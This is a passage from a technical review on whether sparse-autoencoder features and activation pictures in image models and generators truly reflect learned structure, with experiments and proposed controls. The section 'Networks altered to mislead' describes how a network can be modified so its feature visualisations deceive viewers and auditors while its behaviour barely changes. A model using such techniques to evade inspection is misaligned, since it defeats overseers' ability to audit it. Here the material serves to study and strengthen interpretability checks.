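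Their results were more worrying when they made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. Units that people found easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

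In SDXL Turbo, a feature at down.2.1 is active on 6% of images on average. For a feature with this average rate, the top 5% of activating images, from which Surkov and colleagues draw their examples, make up 0.3% of the collection. An image at the 99th percentile is outside that pool, and one at the 95th is near the weak end of the activating images. At the 85th percentile the feature is inactive. The range in which viewers of classifier units began to fail thus covers most of the range in which such a feature is active.

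Part of the 80% may not reflect any understanding of the unit either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reran the task for two of the nine models, replacing the top images with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. With these uninformative references, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants still saw the low-activation images, so they could work out what the unit did not respond to and pick the other photograph.

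Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 does better than ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83% against 80%, but it is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

### Pointing to a feature in a new image

In their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with a task that participants could not solve by elimination. They used SAE features from six vision transformers, all image-recognition networks. Participants saw nine top-activating photographs with heatmaps and one synthetic image, so the results don't show how well either kind of picture works alone. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

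The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. If a feature covers a small area and 80% of the pixels are below the average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. Random clicks on that heatmap would average only 0.35, so 0.5 is a stricter baseline than guessing for such features. The six models' median scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from 71 to 86, which is good evidence that top-activating images with heatmaps help people find a feature in a picture they haven't seen.

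However, it applies to important features rather than randomly chosen ones. For each of 559 photographs, Colin and colleagues chose the three features that contributed most to the model's classification, excluding features active on more than a tenth of all image patches.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, yet DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score of the six models. This is a reason for caution about every judgement by eye, including those on the sloth image, and about readability ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures of features and marked each feature as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. Such ratings measure how clear a feature seems, which may not match how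 accurately people understand it.

Across the six models, those whose features were active in small, concentrated regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among individual units and found no reliable one. Compact heatmaps may therefore help predict a model's average score without being a good reason to trust a particular feature.

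### When a second collection contradicts the first

All these experiments used one photo dataset, ImageNet, for both the reference images and the new ones, so a viewer could do well on them and still be wrong about the feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in the language model BERT by comparing the ten sentences that most activate a neuron in each of four text collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections each suggest a different pattern that looks convincing on its own. Those from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In those from a collection of novels, characters pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

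Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether it was a top list or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Patterns also appeared in 82% of the top lists for random directions in BERT's activity, though there is no reason to think those directions are meaningful.

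Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be alike, so the top ten have something in common even when it is unrelated to the direction. Finally, people are quick to see patterns, with one annotator finding an average of 1.6 per list and another 0.56.

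The first two causes could both affect an image generator. Suppose a feature responds to long, straight, bright edges, and a researcher ranks images made from a furniture shop's kitchen captions. The top images would show steel worktops and glossy cabinets under strip lights, and a viewer would call it a "modern kitchen" feature. With captions about city streets at night, the top images would show neon tubes, lane markings and lit window frames, and a viewer would need to see both sets to think of edges.

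The researcher can then write prompts that separate the two ideas. With made-up activations, the result might be:

| | Long, bright, straight edges | No such edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen** | Steel worktop under strip lights: 4.1 | Candlelit kitchen with rounded clay walls: 0.1 |
| **No kitchen** | Neon tubes in an empty car park: 4.4 | Heap of woollen blankets: 0 |

The high values are in the left column, whereas a kitchen feature would have them along the top row. If only the steel worktop had a high value, the feature would respond only when both properties were present.

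SAE features may be less prone to the illusion than neurons and random directions, because an SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, whereas neurons and random directions have some value on every input. But Surkov and colleagues took both their training prompts and their display images from LAION-COCO, whose captions share a short, plain style. A second collection should differ in style as well as subject, for instance prompts written for an art generator. It also helps if a collection is itself varied. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a text collection with many parts, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them, which makes a consistent pattern more credible. The paper acknowledges that the illusion can still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

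Unusual items can appear among the top activations of many features. In the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. Leaving out these outliers did not remove the illusion, but a researcher should still count how often the same image turns up for unrelated features.

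### What the weaker activations contain

A second collection doesn't help if the viewer again sees only its strongest examples. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles by topic, and compared strong and weak activations of the same feature. One feature's strongest activations were all on words for nuclear weapons. Its weaker ones were on troops, an attack, a threat and a military operation, which seemed to concern international conflict in general. Another feature was most active on the Space Shuttle. It was more weakly active on probes to other planets, but also on the verb "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in a mention of the USS Enterprise.

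The first feature may represent armed conflict, with nuclear weapons as the extreme case, which would make the label from the top examples too narrow. The second seems to mix spaceflight with the words themselves, so no single broader label fits. Kerrigan and colleagues describe narrow peaks and noisier lower ranges as common, but they print only these two examples, so it is unclear how common they are. Image features can have the same problem. Chatzoudis and colleagues found a bird feature that was active on gulls and also on most mallards.

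Weak activations can matter because there can be very many of them, even though each adds little to the model's activity. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 5 on 100 images and 0.5 on another 1,900. The strong images contribute 500 in total and the weak ones 950, almost two thirds of the sum. The 100 strong images are enough to give a viewer a clear example of the feature, but a viewer who wants to predict what happens when they switch the feature off everywhere also has to consider the other 1,900.

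Even with images from the whole activation range, a viewer can't separate properties that always occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* describes a bird feature whose top and low-activation images suggested pale tail feathers, but also fitted a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which settled the question in favour of pale feathers.

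Test inputs written by hand can mislead when they leave out the original context. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that shows a few words around each activation and lets the user type in new text. Five doctoral students tried it. When a user copied a snippet into the test box, the activations could differ from those shown, because the rest of the article had influenced the original ones. In an image generator, activations can likewise depend on the full prompt, the noise and the rest of the scene, so a test should change only one of these at a time.

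### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can deceive the viewer. They altered Inception V1 so that its synthetic images became arbitrary while its behaviour on photographs hardly changed.

Their method adds a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Take one unit $F$ that responds to feathers and another, $D$, that responds to doughnuts. With a large constant $k$, the new unit $A$ computes

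$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

Let $k = 100$. On a photograph of feathers with $F = 8$ and $D = 0$, the first term is zero and the second is 8, so $A$ is 8, the same as the feather unit. During the search for a synthetic image, $E$ is 0, which makes the second term zero and the first equal to $D$, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to a whole layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same synthetic image without changing the network's accuracy.

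The trick works because synthetic images look nothing like photographs, and that difference also matters in unaltered networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared how the ordinary Inception V1 processes photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processes the synthetic image for the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the processing was about as dissimilar as it is for photographs of unrelated classes. This result concerns only synthetic images.

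They also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest is not generally enough to predict its values in between. For almost any unit, another could exist with the same extremes and very different behaviour elsewhere. The proof is about synthetic images, but real images have the same limitation, since two features can share their six top images and differ on all the others.

Real top-activating images can also be manipulated. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to train a model so that the inputs that most activate its units, including those selected from a dataset, suggest a different interpretation of those units. Geirhos and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely even on synthetic and real images together.

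Both attacks were on image classifiers. A developer could presumably build something similar into a generator, because an empty prompt with one feature at every position is at least as easy to recognise as a synthetic image. This is a remote worry for someone studying the published SDXL Turbo. It would matter to an auditor who had to judge a model from feature pictures alone, if the company that supplied it had a reason to hide something.

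### Using the pictures for what they are good at

Top images are still useful. People who saw them did far better than chance at choosing between extreme photographs and at finding SAE features in new ones, and they needed no training. Ranking generated images takes only computing time, whereas testing features on people is expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 20,480 features in the four SDXL Turbo dictionaries would cost about $73,000. Top images can also give a viewer a first idea of what a feature does, which can then be tested. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and the same advice suits real top images.

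Confirming a claim about what a feature does takes three further checks. The first uses a second prompt collection to guard against the kitchen mistake. The second uses samples from all activation levels, with their activations printed beside them, to show whether a feature that responds strongly to a narrow range of images responds weakly to a broad or mixed range. The third is a two-image prediction test like the one in *From Activation to Intervention*. A person or a language model takes the test on new images from both collections, with weak as well as strong activations.

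The pass mark for the third check should depend on how well people do without useful pictures. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If elimination alone gives 60%, as it did for ResNet-50, the chance rises to 13%. In a dictionary of 5,120 features, about 106 would reach that mark by luck in the first case and about 640 in the second. The researcher should therefore first run the test with uninformative references, such as images on which the feature is inactive, and set the mark from the result. At a baseline of 60%, about 18 features would pass by luck if the mark were 18 out of 20.

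## Checking whether a clear picture reflects something the model learned

Even if people can predict a feature's activity on new images, the feature may not be something the generator learned. In a dictionary of thousands of directions, some will match a theme by chance. Similar images also tend to get similar values on almost any measurement, whatever network produces it. And there may be many equally good ways for an SAE to divide the generator's activity, so its features may depend as much on its own training as on the generator. Researchers can check for these problems by comparing the feature with random directions, repeating the analysis on an untrained network and retraining the SAE.

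These checks matter because people find themes so easily, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did in the top lists for random directions in BERT.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in which some parts had to stay random. They used the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared an ordinary SAE with three restricted versions:

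- With a frozen decoder, the feature vectors stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature is active stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the feature vectors.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the feature vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

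The frozen encoder is the closest test of heatmaps and top-activating images, and the frozen decoder is the closest test of empty-prompt images. For dictionaries of the BatchTopK type, the results were:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
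| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing the features alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

The soft-frozen dictionary was also nearly as readable as the ordinary one. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from their top texts, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. It was right 90% of the time for the ordinary dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, training did not affect the features' directions, but about 30% of them still scored above 70%, so a figure showing only the best of them would look convincing.

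The soft-frozen dictionary is still partly learned. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of at most 0.31, concept detection fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. With fully random feature vectors, editing fell to 0.55 while detection hardly fell. So in this model it was easier to get a readable feature by chance than one that changed the output in the intended way.

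The editing test was much less informative on Llama 3 8B. One restricted dictionary had an explained variance of zero but still scored 0.49, against 0.53 for the ordinary one. Across all models and layers, ordinary dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, but often less than a reader of feature pictures would assume.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with an artificial dataset. They made each vector of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE they tested captured about 71% of the variance. TopK, the type that Surkov and colleagues used for SDXL Turbo, found 43% of the true directions. The other three types, including the BatchTopK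 type that Goodfire used, found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the ordinary one.

In the nearest test with pictures, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs at four layers of CLIP, using photographs that activated each feature at four different levels. Some trained features at two of the layers showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many at the other two were ambiguous. The researchers judged clarity by eye and did not score it. The result agrees with Klotz and colleagues' finding that the images for a feature can be almost as similar to each other in an untrained SAE as in a trained one.

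### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test the SAE by comparing it with a random dictionary. To test the network underneath, they can train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any readable features must come from the data, the network's design or the SAE.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomised Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the models by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the networks, had a language model describe the features and predict their activity from the descriptions, and scored the predictions. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the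 random network scored lower in the smallest. As a control, they gave the trained network fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore depended on real structure, but that structure could come from the text rather than from what the model had learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many rare items, such as individual words, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. In support of this, a feature's strongest activations in the random networks tended to fall on one word or a few. In the trained network, they spread over more words at deeper layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful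 chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are less directly visible in the input than words are.

For images, the equivalent of a single word may be a colour. A random network will respond differently to a red patch than to a blue one, so an SAE could find a "red" feature in it. Shabalin and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' result when they warn that their own scores for FLUX may reflect simple traits such as colour, and they leave testing this to future work. By this reasoning, red images are weak evidence that a generator has learned something, while images of people hugging in many styles and colours are stronger.

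SDXL Turbo needs a variation on this control because, in its one-step setting, the network's only inputs are noise and the text vectors, and with random weights it can't draw a picture. A researcher could keep the trained text encoder, randomise the denoising network, train an SAE on the updates of the same block, and rank captions by each feature's activation. They could then display the images that the ordinary SDXL Turbo generates from the same captions and noise. If a feature only registers the word "giraffe", its top images would all show giraffes. But its heatmap shouldn't match the giraffe's position, because there is no reason for a random network to be more active where the ordinary one draws the giraffe. If this is right, a good heatmap is better evidence of learning than a good set of top images. Border features may be an exception, since convolution layers treat the edge of a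 grid differently even before training.

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that had run either the untrained-network control or the random-direction control on an image generator.

### Training the dictionary again

If a feature is a real part of the generator, a second SAE should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs to maximise the average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match.

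The SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that appeared in both SAEs were easier to describe on average, but a clear description did not guarantee that a feature would appear in both. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Someone who saw only that SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words.

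Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. The SDXL Turbo dictionaries have only 5,120 features each, which should make them more reproducible, but the later versions with $k = 160$ may be less reproducible than the $k = 10$ versions behind the published pictures. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an SAE with only 15 features, retrained with five seeds, matched 93.3% of them on average. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same, and that frequent and clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones. It recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction.

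Vision models have the problem too. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on the image-recognition network DINOv2 with four seeds. When features from different runs were paired as closely as possible, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5. The researchers take this to mean that roughly half of the concepts return and half are new, but it could also mean that every feature returns in a partly similar form. For example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a best match of 0.58 in another. That match is poor but not accidental, since a random direction in the 1,280 dimensions of SDXL Turbo's updates would have a best match of only about 0.1 among 5,120 other random directions.

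Fel and colleagues proposed building each feature vector from averages of real data points, and reported much higher stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced that stability to all runs starting with the same feature vectors. When the starting vectors differed, the method gave no advantage in their tests on language data. Training with a second seed therefore tests stability only if the seed changes the initial weights.

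A feature can also fail to return while the information it carries does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) attributes much of the instability to this. Suppose one SAE finds three perpendicular features, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

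No pair has a similarity above 0.67, so none of the features counts as shared, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If the features in the first set represent fur, stripes and orange, those in the second represent blends of the three. A researcher could then be confident that the generator represents something about tigers' coats, but not that it has a separate "stripes" feature.

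### Larger dictionaries and split features

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger one. This appears to have happened in Goodfire's dictionary for SDXL Turbo, which has nine separate cat features but none for a whole cat's head. Goodfire describes only one dictionary, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have had a single cat-head feature.

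Each of the nine features could have excellent top-activating images even if the split only reflects how many features the SAE had available, so clear images don't show that "close-up of a cat's face" is a basic concept in SDXL Turbo. Splitting can also make an important concept look unimportant, because removing one feature leaves eight others that may still produce the cat.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that enlarging a dictionary adds new information as well as splitting existing features. They added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the model's activations. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information already in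 the dictionary, so they had to replace existing features rather than be added alongside them.

Some features in the larger dictionaries combined several smaller ones. In the paper's illustration, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Training rewards descriptions that use fewer features, so the larger dictionary will tend to learn "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The top images for that feature would all show blue squares but give a false idea of how the network works.

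To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature vectors of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a single correct list of features.

### Features that look important because they cancel

With thousands of features to choose from, researchers often start with those whose removal does the most damage to the model's performance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) finds that this can select the least reproducible features. The paper covers ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but no image generators. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

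The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activity, between 70% and 99.9% in these models. An SAE can represent it with one feature or with several that each point partly along it. In a two-dimensional example, let the activity be $(10, 0)$. One feature $(1, 0)$ with an activation of 10 is enough. But two features can do the same job:

$$8.33 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 8.33 \times (0.6,\ -0.8) \approx (10,\ 0)$$

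The second components cancel, so removing the first feature leaves $(5, -6.67)$, which contains a large component that was never in the activity. The model's output gets worse, which makes the feature seem important, although SAE training could have produced countless other pairs. Training with another seed will usually produce a different set of features.

The effect was strong in models where one direction accounted for nearly all the variation, and absent in the two Gemma models, where it accounted for 70–78%. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Ordinary seed dependence remained, and the share of features that recurred across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

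A dominant direction also inflates explained variance. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variation and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

When $w = 0.99$, only 1% of the variance lies outside the share $w$, so an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained leaves 20% of that remainder unexplained. One dictionary for Qwen 2.5 explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside $w$.

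Image generators may have a similar problem. Shabalin and colleagues equalised the directions in FLUX before training, which should reduce the problem there. The dictionary in which Xu and colleagues found near-perfect reconstruction with few features in use would be a good one to test. It is not known whether SDXL Turbo is affected. Until someone checks, testing with a second seed is especially important for features whose removal changes the picture dramatically.

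### What the 2026 evaluation of vision SAEs found

Chiaburu and colleagues, who scored features by how well a language model's description predicts their activity, tested three types of SAE on three image-recognition networks (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three photo collections. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs very well, with scores from 0.89 to 0.99, but the correlation between predicted and real activations was much lower:

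| Type of SAE | Features active per patch | Correlation, range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | about 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit chooses features one after another, each time to explain what the earlier ones left over.

The poor result for TopK doesn't directly apply to SDXL Turbo, because the TopK dictionary tested was hardly sparse. It used a fifth of its features for every patch, while the $k = 10$ dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues use 0.2%. But density can't fully explain the poor result, because the standard SAEs were even denser and scored higher.

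The usual measures of an SAE's quality, such as reconstruction and sparsity, mostly did not agree with each other in these experiments. Sparsity and the overlap between feature vectors did correlate strongly, but the sparser dictionaries had more overlap. The linear representation hypothesis predicts the opposite, because it holds that a network gives each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. No single score, including the specificity score for SDXL Turbo, is therefore a safe substitute for checking the features themselves.

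As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled each feature's image patch descriptions so that they no longer matched the patches' activations. For one dictionary, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The original score must therefore have reflected what was in the active patches, not just the general subject of the images.

### The case for using SAEs anyway

Most of these critics don't recommend giving up on SAEs. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. Korznikov and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say a design that clearly beat their restricted versions would be better evidence of real features.

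Someone editing images may not care whether another seed would have produced the same feature, as long as the feature works. The best support for this view comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that a single feature chosen by its images achieved 79% of the reference direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro-1-PixArt, averaged over 15 dictionaries.

The main results don't include a random direction of equal length, however, and even a random direction would show some gain if the best strength were chosen for each case. Comparing the two search methods gives a minimum for how much the choice of feature contributes. On SANA-Sprint, searching for the difference between "red dress" and "dress" raised the average gain from 0.0218 to 0.0306, compared with 0.0388 for the reference. Both searches had the same number of strengths available, so the increase of 0.0088, or 23% of the reference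 gain, must come from choosing better features. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the corresponding figure is only 7%. The true contribution is probably larger, but measuring it would require testing a random direction.

### Four controls for an image generator

A minimal set of controls for SDXL Turbo or a similar model would be:

| Control | How to make it | Result that counts against the feature |
|---|---|---|
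| Random direction of equal length | Put a random vector in place of the feature vector, with the same seed, strength and positions. | The image changes in much the same way. |
| Shuffled heatmap | Show each image with the feature's map from another image. | The label fits the wrong regions as well as the right ones. |
| Second SAE seed | Retrain with different initial weights and find the closest feature. | No close match exists, or its pictures suggest something else. |
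| Untrained model | Randomise the denoising network, keep the text encoder and train a new SAE. | Equally clear features appear. |

The random vector should have the same spread over directions as the block's real updates. A completely random one would mostly point in directions that the generator hardly uses, so almost any feature would look good by comparison. Swapping whole heatmaps between images is better than scrambling the cells of one, because a scrambled map is obviously fake. If a feature has no match under a second seed, the researcher should check whether a small group of features covers the same directions before rejecting it.

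The first two controls need only a few extra images per feature. Testing a second seed requires training another SAE, and testing the untrained model requires that as well as collecting a new set of updates.

People should judge the real and control pictures without knowing which are which. Suppose they see 50 grids of top images from real features and 50 control grids from the untrained model, and find a clear theme in 45 of the real grids and 30 of the controls. A grid with a clear theme then has a 60% chance ($45/75$) of coming from a real feature, compared with 50% for a grid picked at random. If only 5 of the controls had a clear theme, the chance would be 90%.
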